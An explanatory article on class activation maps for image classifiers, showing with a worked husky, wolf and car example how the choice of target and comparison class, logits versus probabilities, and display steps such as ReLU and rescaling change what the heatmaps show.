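# How the choice of comparison class changes class activation maps in image classifiers

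## What a class activation map computes, and where a comparison enters

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap that shows which regions of an image raise a classifier's score for one class. For a photograph of a dog and the class "husky", the map is bright wherever the network's features count toward "husky". *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. Its networks learned only from whole-image labels, with no boxes or outlines marking the objects, yet their last layers held usable information about location. Many methods have grown from this, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that generate, refine, evaluate or analyse such maps. People use the maps to check whether a classifier relied on the object or on its background, and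 as a low-effort first step in locating objects that nobody has outlined by hand.

A classifier chooses among classes, and an image region that supports "husky" may support "wolf" just as strongly. Whether a heatmap for "husky" should highlight that region depends on what "husky" is compared with. The target class is the class whose score the map should explain, and the comparison class is the class or set of classes it is compared with.

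### From the image to a score for each class

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose layers slide small learned filters across the image. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, or channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned feature responds at each place in the image. The networks that Zhou and colleagues modified had 1,024 channels of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a sizeable patch of the image.

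Two operations turn this stack into scores. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with the mean of its cells, which preserves how much of the feature the image contains but not where it appears. A final linear layer has one weight for each pair of channel and class. For each class, it multiplies the channel means by that class's weights, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the class's raw score, or logit.

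As an example, we can use an invented classifier small enough to work through by hand. It has three classes (husky, wolf and car), three channels and no biases. The channels respond to fur, to the dark-and-white face mask of a husky, and to snow. The image has four cells, one each for the animal's face, its body, some snow and some sky.

| Channel | Face | Body | Snow | Sky | Mean | Husky weight | Wolf weight | Car weight |
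|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Face mask | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fur has the same weight for husky and wolf. The face mask raises only the husky logit, and snow raises only the wolf logit. A network can learn a snow weight like this when most of its wolf photographs show snow. The husky logit is 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 5, the wolf logit is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, and the car logit is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5.

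### From scores to probabilities

Most classifiers pass their logits through the softmax function. Writing $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. The three logits become probabilities of about 0.730 for husky, 0.269 for wolf and 0.001 for car. Every class's logit appears in the denominator, so no class's probability depends on its own logit alone. If the wolf logit fell from 4 to 3, the husky logit would stay at 5 while the husky probability rose from 0.730 to 0.880. Softmax also responds only to differences between logits, so the predictions do not pin down the logits themselves.

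Other classifiers end in a separate sigmoid for each class, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which maps that class's logit to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits. The same three logits would give 0.993, 0.982 and 0.182, which add up to more than 2 because each output represents a separate yes-or-no decision. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, add a sigmoid branch to a trained network and draw their heatmaps from it, while the original softmax branch still supplies the predicted label.

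In a two-class task with one sigmoid output, a single logit serves both classes, with a high value indicating one and a low value the other. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove that under gradient-descent training the weights behind this logit are equivalent to the difference between the two weight vectors of a two-class softmax. For example, a softmax over only husky (logit 5) and wolf (logit 4) gives husky 0.731, the same as the sigmoid of 5 − 4. For this reason, Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, describe maps of a single sigmoid output as already contrastive. With three or more softmax classes, the formula for a logit includes no such comparison.

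### The map

Pooling discards location, but one can put it back. Instead of averaging each channel first and weighting it afterwards, one applies the class's weights at each cell. That is the whole of the method. With $F_k(x,y)$ for the value of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that channel for class $c$, the class activation map is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, F_k(x,y)$$

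The link to the score follows from swapping the order of two sums. If the grid has $Z$ cells and the class has bias $b_c$, then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} F_k(x,y) = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

Apart from the bias, the logit is the average of the map's cells. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, so in their notation the cells add up to the logit, and they set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. Either way, the map divides the logit, excluding any bias, fully among its cells, which most heatmaps don't do.

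For the invented classifier the three maps are these:

| Target class | Face | Body | Snow | Sky | Average = logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.730 |
| Wolf | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.269 |
| Car | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.001 |

The face cell of the husky map, for instance, is 2 × 2 from fur plus 2 × 4 from the mask. The husky and wolf maps are both plain maps, each computed only from its own target's logit. The body cell adds 8 to both maps, so it is strong evidence for a furry animal but no evidence of which of the two it is. A viewer can't tell this from the husky map alone.

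### Grad-CAM

The formula above needs a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Many networks do not, and Zhou and colleagues had to strip layers from theirs and retrain them, at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy in most cases. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by reading the weights off the network's gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the logit would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these rates over the cells of a channel and uses the average as the channel's weight:

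$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_k(x,y)}$$

If a network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient of the logit for class $c$ is $w_k^c / Z$ at every cell of channel $k$, where $Z$ is the number of cells. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, so its weight equals the CAM weight divided by $Z$. In the invented classifier, the fur weight for husky becomes 2/4 = 0.5 and the husky map becomes (3, 2, 0, 0), a quarter of the plain map in every cell. Selvaraju and colleagues derive this constant in their appendix and point out that scaling the map for display removes it. If the network pools by summing, the two sets of weights are equal.

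If there are more layers, or layers of another kind, between the feature maps and the score, the gradients can differ from cell to cell, and averaging them can badly distort the map. Suppose the final layer had a separate weight for each cell of the fur channel, +3 at the face and −1 at each of the other three. Fur would then add 6 to the logit through the face and subtract 4 through the body. The four gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM would give fur no weight and show neither effect. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels, would return (6, −4, 0, 0). *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that HiResCAM reflects the locations the model used in any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, and that Grad-CAM carries no such guarantee.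 Faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what drives the model's output, is a separate question from comparison. It doesn't affect the invented classifier, because CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all agree on it up to the factor of four.

Other methods find the weights without gradients. Score-CAM, for example, masks the image with each feature map, runs the network again, and measures the resulting score. Eshghi and colleagues write nearly all CAM methods as a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a display function. In this form, the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the weights and which layer they use.

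### What the display removes

Heatmaps rarely show the raw map. Software enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the photograph, which is fairly harmless, and usually also changes the values in two ways that cause problems.

The first change is ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to the finished map because they want only the features with a positive influence on the target, and they expect negative cells to belong to other categories in the image. ReLU also helps locate objects. In their test on the ImageNet validation images, they drew a box around the brightest region and measured how often the box or the label was wrong. Removing ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent.

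Drawing a good box, however, is different from explaining a score. If negative cells tend to belong to rival categories, ReLU removes the part of the map most relevant to a comparison. In the invented classifier, it erases the whole car map, including the evidence that fur counts against "car". *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) objects that ReLU can hide misleading features in the same way. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) adds that a displayed zero suggests the model is insensitive to that location, which a negative value does not imply. In the invented classifier, changing the fur would change the car logit, even though the map shows zero there.

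The second change is rescaling, which stretches each map to fill the range from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues give the two usual recipes. One drops the negative values and divides by the map's maximum:

$$\frac{\max(0, M_c)}{\max M_c}$$

The other, min-max scaling, subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

$$\frac{M_c - \min M_c}{\max M_c - \min M_c}$$

A third version divides by the maximum but keeps the negative values. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) treats this as another way of ignoring negative values, since the brightness threshold used to pick out an object is normally positive.

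Under either of the two usual recipes, the husky map becomes (1, 0.67, 0, 0) and the wolf map becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Both now peak at 1, although the raw peaks were 12 and 8. The body cell has a raw value of 8 for both classes, but it now looks a third weaker for husky than for wolf, so comparing the two pictures would wrongly suggest that the body favours wolf. Min-max scaling without ReLU distorts the car map even more. It turns (−2, −4, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, 1, 1), so the snow and the sky look like the best evidence for a car, although they are only the places with no evidence against one.

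Li and colleagues found errors of this type in real networks. In a model that told cats from dogs with 99 percent accuracy, a picture of a cat showed higher activation for "dog" than a correctly classified picture of a dog did. To correct this, they keep the negative values and scale every map by the spread of values over the whole dataset. Across eight datasets, this raised the agreement between map brightness and the model's logits by 10.7 to 64.2 percent, which is good evidence that scaling each image separately discards real information. A shared scale makes maps of different images comparable, but the user still has to choose what to compare "husky" with.

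### Three places where a comparison enters

The classes in the training set come in before anyone draws a map. The plain formula contains only the target's weights, but those weights are the product of training, and training rewards the network for telling the target apart from whatever else is in the dataset. In the invented classifier, fur is enough to separate husky from car. The husky weight on the face mask earns its keep because wolves have fur too, and a network that had never met a wolf would have had much less reason to learn it. The term "comparison classes" in this sense comes from Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*. They write a trained classifier as

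$$C = \mathrm{CNN}_c(c_i \mid c_r)$$

where $c_i$ is the class to be mapped and $c_r$ the classes it is set against. Ordinary practice fixes $c_r$ as every class in the dataset and gives the matter no further thought; Meng and colleagues varied it, and the maps changed. A plain map is therefore not free of comparison. Its comparison is hidden in the weights.

A comparison can also enter through the choice of score to explain, which requires no retraining. A map of the husky logit uses the husky weights, while a map of the husky probability also depends on every other class, because they all appear in the denominator of the softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM on the score before softmax, but *CE-FAM* (2025), which extends the method to visual concepts, prints the Grad-CAM formula with the softmax probability instead. Wang and Wang complain that researchers routinely blur this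 distinction. They attribute part of the problem to software, since models built in PyTorch usually leave out the final softmax, so even methods designed to explain a probability end up explaining a logit.

Taking the weights from logits or from probabilities can change the map a great deal. *Score-CAM* (2019) shows this with an image of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, for which the network predicts the dog. With weights taken from the logits, the map for "cat" covered both animals. With weights taken from the probabilities, it picked out the cat. The image, network and target class were the same in both cases, but one image and one method do not show that probabilities always give the better map.

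Finally, the user can name a reference class. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) computes the map from the target's logit minus a multiple of the reference class's logit. The result is a contrast map, meaning a map of the target's score minus some combination of other classes' scores. It requires only the reference class's score from the same network, not a picture of that class, and the user can choose a class closely related to the target or a very different one.

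Many users never make this choice because the software has a default. According to its *Introduction*, pytorch-grad-cam explains the highest-scoring class when the user specifies no target, though it also accepts custom targets that combine several classes. For the example image, the default would be the plain husky map, which shows the body's shared fur at two-thirds of full brightness. A user who wanted to know why the answer was husky and not wolf would have to specify that comparison.

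## What changes when only the target class is changed

Changing only the target class, while keeping the photograph and network the same, shows how the choice of class affects a map. Class sensitivity is how much the map changes. The right amount of change depends on the two classes, although researchers often treat high sensitivity as the mark of a good method. If a photograph shows a zebra beside an elephant, the maps for the two animals should highlight different places. In a photograph of a single husky, "husky" and "wolf" are competing labels for the same animal, so their maps may rightly overlap. A class such as "no lesion" in a medical scan doesn't correspond to anything a map could highlight.

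### What the formula predicts

The feature maps depend only on the image and the network. Changing the target from class $c$ to class $d$ therefore changes nothing but the weights, and the two plain maps differ by

$$M_c(x,y) - M_d(x,y) = \sum_k \left(w_k^c - w_k^d\right) F_k(x,y)$$

A channel with the same weight for both classes drops out when one class's map is subtracted from the other's. In the invented classifier, fur has a weight of 2 for both husky and wolf, so it doesn't affect the husky map minus the wolf map, which is (8, 0, −4, 0). The face favours husky, the snow favours wolf, and the body favours neither. The four cells average 1, which is the gap between the logits 5 and 4. Because positive and negative cells can cancel, two classes can have almost equal scores but quite different maps.

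The fur weights for husky and car have opposite signs, 2 and −1, which affects the rank correlation of their maps. Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the cells in the same order of brightness and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 for husky and wolf, and −0.78 for husky and car.

Maps can also look alike when the weights differ, if all the channels respond in the same places. Suppose every feature map has the same spatial pattern $G$ and differs only in its strength $a_k$. Then

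$$M_c(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k^c \, a_k\Big)\, G(x,y)$$

and every class gets the same pattern multiplied by one number. Take a photograph without snow in which the fur channel reads (2, 4, 0, 0) and the face-mask channel reads (1, 2, 0, 0). The husky map is (6, 12, 0, 0) and the wolf map is (4, 8, 0, 0). The logits are 4.5 and 3, but rescaling turns both maps into (0.5, 1, 0, 0), and the viewer sees the same picture twice. Small objects bring real networks close to this case, because on a coarse grid all the features of a small object fall into the same few cells.

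The choice of layer also matters, because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. It can therefore separate a dog from a cat only if some channels respond to one and not the other, and channels in earlier layers often respond to both. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, use this to explain why Grad-CAM works poorly outside the last convolutional layer. They measured how often the brightest point of a map fell on an object of the target class. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3 percent at its best layer, but at most layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 69.6 percent.

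### Two objects in one picture

Zhou and colleagues drew a map of one photograph for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. The map for "dome", the correct label, highlighted the round upper part of the building, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Changing the target class can therefore move the highlighted region in a plain map, at least when the two classes depend on features in different places.

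The same behaviour appears in a method that is not a CAM. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, July 2026) describes a search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a chosen output of the network roughly unchanged when blurred or distorted content replaces the rest. For a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, the network, a vision transformer, gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. With "ice cream" as the target, the mask lay on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and with "chocolate sauce" it lay on the brown drizzle. Each mask was limited to about 1.5 percent of the image.

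This is a single picture, and a search for the smallest sufficient region tends to drop evidence that a CAM would show. A husky's body might be missing from such a mask because the face was enough. The example is still useful because the two classes were almost tied. A close second class may look like the first, but it can also be something else in the scene, and softmax has to divide the probability between the two.

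Some methods produce nearly the same map even when the target class changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a class's logit and passes it back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, until the shares reach the pixels. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied standard LRP to a photograph containing a zebra and an African elephant. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were nearly the same, and each showed both animals. They also tested three networks more widely and found that maps for the top three classes hardly differed from one another, or from a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred.

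On a picture of a cat and a dog, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) obtained practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Shared evidence does not explain this well, since the animals stand in different places and a network that recognises both must have features that tell them apart. Gu and colleagues attributed such similarity to the pattern of active units, which stays the same whatever class one explains. *When Explanations Lie*, the 2019 paper, rejects that explanation and attributes the similarity to the propagation rule. The standard rule counts only positive contributions, so each step backward multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same output. The choice of class then changes only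 the overall strength of the map, and rescaling removes even that difference.

CAM does not have this defect. It applies the class's weights directly to the last feature maps, so there is no long chain of layers in which the effect of the chosen class could be lost. Sixt and colleagues list both CAM and Grad-CAM among the methods that avoid the problem. The zebra and elephant picture is therefore evidence against one rule for propagating relevance. When CAMs for two classes look alike, the cause must be the weights, the feature maps or the display.

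### One object, two candidate classes

When two classes compete for one object, near-identical maps may be correct. Suppose the husky in the invented example turns its head, hiding its face mask, and there is no snow. Only the fur channel responds, with (2, 4, 0, 0). The husky and wolf maps are now both (4, 8, 0, 0), and both logits are 3. The fur response supports both classes equally, so different maps would misrepresent the network.

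In less extreme cases, the maps for different target classes are largely the same, and a plain map shows the shared part together with the small part that differs. Methods designed to increase class sensitivity do not always isolate this difference. Gu and colleagues modified LRP by subtracting a map for the other classes. This separated the zebra from the elephant, but they acknowledge that similar classes still received similar maps.

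### Measuring the overlap

In *CASE* (2025, revised September 2026), Williamson, Ji and Dwyer present a statistical test for class sensitivity. For each image, they draw one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the runner-up, then compute the overlap between the brightest 5 percent of pixels in each. Their null hypothesis is that the median overlap across images is at least 50 percent. They test it with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account how far each image's overlap is above or below 50 percent. If the p-value is below 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis and count the maps as distinct.

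They applied the test to four convolutional networks and six methods: Grad-CAM, four of its relatives, and their own method, also called CASE, which removes from the target's gradient the part it shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. For each network and dataset they sampled 1,000 images and kept those that the network classified correctly. These are the p-values on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

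| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

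The test did not reject the null hypothesis for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, ResNet or VGG, and rejected it on DenseNet only at the last convolution. Williamson and colleagues conclude that most existing methods fail to distinguish competing classes. With the layers they chose for the main test, the five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases. Using the normalisation layer instead of the convolution on DenseNet lowers this to 6 of 20.

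The evidence from the second dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 classes, is more limited. Williamson and colleagues report results only for DenseNet-201, which they retrained five times from different random starting points. Every method rejected the null hypothesis each time. This shows that DenseNet's result does not depend on a lucky training run, but the experiment does not test whether Grad-CAM would fail on the other three networks with this dataset.

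#### Why the DenseNet layers disagree

The small size of DenseNet's last convolution seems a simpler explanation for its low overlap than the sparse, selective features to which Williamson and colleagues attribute it. Each layer in DenseNet-201's final block produces only 32 new channels, which the network joins to the output of earlier layers, so that 1,920 channels reach the normalisation layer. For most classes, an average of just under 20 of the convolution's 32 channels are active (about 60 percent), compared with roughly 1,050 of the 1,920 at the normalisation layer (about 55 percent). The convolution is therefore hardly sparser than the normalisation layer.

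A map drawn from that convolution therefore leaves out the other 1,888 channels that feed the logit, along with any evidence in them that the two classes share. Only a ReLU, average pooling and the linear classifier follow the normalisation layer, so a map drawn there comes much closer to accounting for the whole logit. The convolution's maps may differ between classes partly because they omit those channels, which weakens the case for treating it as the better layer to explain.

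#### What a failed test means

For Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, a p-value of 0.87 leaves it uncertain whether the median overlap exceeds half, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it. The overlap very probably does exceed half on ResNet and VGG, where the p-values are 1, because a one-sided test gives a value that high only when the data are strongly against an overlap below half. But two maps that share 60 percent of their brightest pixels still differ in the rest, and the test covers only the brightest 5 percent of the image.

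The threshold for passing is also lenient, as Williamson and colleagues themselves say. Two sets of pixels chosen at random, each covering 5 percent of the image, would overlap by 5 percent on average, so a method could pass with nearly ten times that overlap.

The size of the mask also affects the result. ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so a mask of 5 percent of the image covers about two and a half cells, and the test mostly compares where the two maps peak. In the invented classifier, the brightest cell is the face for husky and the body for wolf, so a one-cell mask gives an overlap of zero even though the body adds 8 to both maps. With a two-cell mask, the overlap is at least half. Williamson and colleagues tried masks of 10 and 15 percent only with their own method, and its overlap rose as the mask grew.

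The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how much the maps should overlap. The runner-up often looks like the winning class, and then a faithful plain map should repeat much of the evidence. A second test in the same paper supports this doubt, because on VGG the pixels that best distinguished the classes were not the ones the prediction depended on most. Williamson and colleagues masked the brightest 5 percent of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. LayerCAM and Score-CAM had both failed the overlap test, yet masking their regions lowered confidence by 0.154 and 0.147 on average, compared with 0.132 for CASE.

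### Pairs of unlike classes

Williamson and colleagues expect the maps for "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than those for "terrier" and "poodle", but they never test this. Every pair in their experiment consists of an image's top two predictions, and they do not sort the pairs by similarity. Some pairs must be classes that look alike, and others must be separate objects in the scene, like the ice cream and the chocolate sauce. They therefore have no separate measurement to support their claim that methods fail even for semantically distinct classes.

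Rebuffi and colleagues come closer to testing unlike classes. For 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, they compared the map for the class that the network VGG-16 ranked highest with the map for the class it ranked last. In one image, these were a Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. Guided backpropagation, an older method that traces positive gradients back to the pixels, gave rank correlations close to 1, so its maps hardly depended on the class. Grad-CAM's correlations were negative, meaning that its map for the bottom class tended to be dark where its map for the top class was bright.

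A negative correlation can be a sign of faithfulness. Rebuffi and colleagues instead consider a correlation near zero ideal, arguing that the bottom class is absent from the image, so its map should be uninformative. But a plain map averages to the logit, apart from the bias, and the class with the lowest logit is likely to have negative weights on the features present. The car map in the invented classifier is negative on the animal for this reason, and it correctly shows why the car logit is low.

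*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) scores class sensitivity by the similarity between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, with lower similarity counting as better. This is a much easier test than comparing the top two classes, because the lowest-scoring class is the most likely to have weights opposed to those of the highest-scoring class. A method that passes may still produce the same map for similar classes, such as husky and wolf.

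On two versions of the VGG network, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped heavily for the first- and second-ranked classes and tended to be opposites for the first- and last-ranked. This pattern follows from the formula if classes with similar scores tend to have similar weights. However, the two results come from separate studies that used different measures. A direct test would use the same images throughout, choose several increasingly dissimilar rival classes for each image, and measure all the maps in the same way.

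### When the class is an absence

A class such as "no lesion" is defined by the absence of an object. The final feature maps in a typical network contain no negative values, so such a class can get a high logit in two ways. It can have a large bias and negative weights on the features of the missing object, or positive weights on whatever usually appears in that object's place.

We can add the class "no animal" to the invented classifier, with a bias of 3 and a weight of −2 on fur. If we remove the husky from the photograph and leave the snow, the fur channel falls to zero and the logit is 3. The map is zero everywhere because the whole score comes from the bias, which has no location. If we replace the bias with a weight of 3 on snow, the logit is still 3, but the map becomes (0, 0, 12, 0) and highlights the snow. A viewer might conclude that the first network detected nothing and the second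 wrongly used snow as evidence, although both give this picture the same score.

When the animal is present, the informative part of the "no animal" map is negative. For the original photograph, the bias version gives (−4, −8, 0, 0), which correctly marks the husky as evidence against the class, but ReLU would erase these negative values. This is easier to see in a two-class network with a single output, where the map for absence is the map for presence with its sign reversed.

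In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared class-specific methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. For a malignant case, all the methods highlighted the lesion, although Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse. For a case without a lesion, the maps varied more between methods, which they attribute to the lack of a localised target. They show only one case of each kind, and the network was right only 57 percent of the time, so some of the variation may arise because it had not learned the task well.

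Another test measured how quickly the network's confidence fell as the regions that each method ranked highest were removed. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336, where lower is better, although their no-lesion maps looked different. The tie doesn't show that their no-lesion maps were equally good, because the score averages over all three classes and good maps of malignant scans could offset poor maps of healthy ones.

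The same study provides indirect evidence that changing the target matters. Poolpol and colleagues removed the target from Grad-CAM by averaging its maps over the three classes. The removal score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, near the 0.512 of a random ranking. The averaged version also used absolute gradients where the original used ReLU, so the loss of the target may not explain all of the change. Still, the result suggests that most of Grad-CAM's advantage over chance came from targeting a specific class. This test doesn't require deciding how much two maps should overlap, because it measures whether class-specific differences help predict the network's behaviour.

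### Changing the network instead of the class

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is often cited in discussions of class sensitivity, but it tested how maps change when the network changes and the image and target class stay the same. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. The other trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A method whose maps stay the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation failed.

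A method can pass these tests without being sensitive to the target class at all. For example, a method that ignores the target and adds up the feature maps returns (6, 4, 4, 0) for husky, wolf and car alike in the invented classifier. Randomising the filters that produce the feature maps would completely change this result, so the method would respond to the network's weights and still be useless for comparing classes.

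Randomising only the final layer is more like changing the target class. In the CAM formula, moving from "husky" to "wolf" replaces one list of weights with another, and randomising the layer substitutes an arbitrary list. This explains why Sixt and colleagues found that the methods whose maps changed little when the network was randomised also gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. But an arbitrary list of weights is far more like the weights for a dissimilar class than those for a similar one. Adebayo and colleagues' result for Grad-CAM is therefore consistent with the heavy overlap that Williamson and colleagues found between its maps for the top two classes.

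The choice of images affects the results of both weight randomisation and class sensitivity tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of weight randomisation depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the test used composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label. Sixt and colleagues make a similar point about class sensitivity. Standard datasets mostly show one kind of object per image, so researchers can fail to notice that a method highlights the main object whatever the target class until they test it on an image with two kinds, such as a zebra and an elephant.

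## Why the predictions do not fix the map of a single class

Two networks can give every image the same probabilities and still produce different plain maps for the same class. Adding the same amount to every class's logit (a common shift) changes a plain map but not the softmax output. Part of the map therefore cannot be checked against the predictions.

### Adding the same amount to every class

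Take a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, and add the same number $d$ to every class's weight on channel $k$. If $\bar F_k$ is the mean of that channel's cells, the logit of each class $c$ becomes

$$S'_c = S_c + d\,\bar F_k$$

The added term varies from image to image but not from class to class. In the softmax it becomes a factor that cancels:

$$P'_c = \frac{e^{S_c}\, e^{d\bar F_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}\, e^{d\bar F_k}} = P_c$$

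Every probability stays the same for every image. The plain map, however, changes wherever the channel responds:

$$M'_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + d\,F_k(x,y)$$

In the invented classifier, suppose we add 3 to every class's snow weight. The snow channel has a mean of 1, so the husky, wolf and car logits rise from 5, 4 and −1.5 to 8, 7 and 1.5. The probabilities are still 0.730, 0.269 and 0.001, but the maps are different:

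| Map | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | (12, 8, 0, 0) | (12, 8, 12, 0) |
| Wolf | (4, 8, 4, 0) | (4, 8, 16, 0) |
| Car | (−2, −4, 0, 0) | (−2, −4, 12, 0) |
| Husky minus wolf | (8, 0, −4, 0) | (8, 0, −4, 0) |

In the husky map, the snow is now as bright as the face, although snow still favours wolf over husky by the same amount as before. Only the difference between the two maps shows this amount correctly both before and after the change.

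A negative $d$ can remove evidence from the map. Subtracting 3 from every fur weight turns the husky map into (6, −4, 0, 0), and ReLU would set the body's −4 to 0. Oh and Noh call this "sign collapse" and list it as a separate distortion from the additive shift, but the two have the same algebra with opposite signs.

Shifting several channels at once can make a map blank. If we subtract the husky weights (2 for fur, 2 for the face mask, 0 for snow) from every class's weights, the husky weights all become zero. The logits are now 0, −1 and −6.5, the probabilities are unchanged, and the husky map is blank for every photograph. In this kind of network, a shift can add only patterns that the channels already contain, so no shift could brighten the sky in the example, where no channel responds.

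### Which maps a common shift cannot change

Suppose a map adds up the class maps with a coefficient $a_c$ for each class. The shift changes it by

$$d\,\Big(\sum_c a_c\Big)\,F_k(x,y)$$

A contrast map is therefore unaffected by common shifts only if its class coefficients sum to zero. Husky minus wolf has coefficients 1 and −1, so the shift cancels, while a plain map has the single coefficient 1 and changes by the whole shift. Subtracting only 0.6 times the wolf map would leave 40 percent of the shift.

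Wang and Wang use a linear model to show that the target's logit minus the average of its rivals' logits also stays the same when the same term is added to every logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove the same for gradients of the softmax probability. In such a gradient, the gradient of the target's logit has the coefficient $P_t(1-P_t)$ and that of each rival's logit has $-P_tP_j$. These coefficients add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

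The rule also applies to scores that subtract the rivals but are not pure comparisons. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proposes explaining the sum of the target's logit and the logarithm of its probability, so that the map does not fade when the network is almost certain. The coefficients of the log-probability part sum to zero, but the extra logit brings the total to 1, so a common shift changes this map as much as it changes the plain map. For the invented classifier, this score gives a husky map of about (14.2, 8.0, −1.1, 0), and the third cell rises to about 10.9 after the snow shift.

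### Same outputs, different maps

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built a matched pair of networks from VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. To make the second network, they summed the activations over all channels in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged.

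They then used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball in a photograph. In the altered network, the map drawn from the logit highlighted the upper left corner. With "maze" as the target, the original network's map followed the lines painted on the grass, while the altered network's map still highlighted the corner. A photograph of a dog gave a similar result. Maps drawn from the probabilities were the same for both networks in every case.

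The three maps are only illustrations, but the algebra shows that the logit gradients change for any image while the probability gradients don't. A bright corner isn't guaranteed, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each channel, so a large gradient in one cell slightly increases the weight of the whole channel. Where the extra brightness appears depends on where those channels respond.

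Lerma and Lucas point out that someone could plant such a change in a public model repository, and that users would struggle to notice it because the outputs are identical. They also suggest that a similar change could arise unintentionally during training, although their experiment does not test this.

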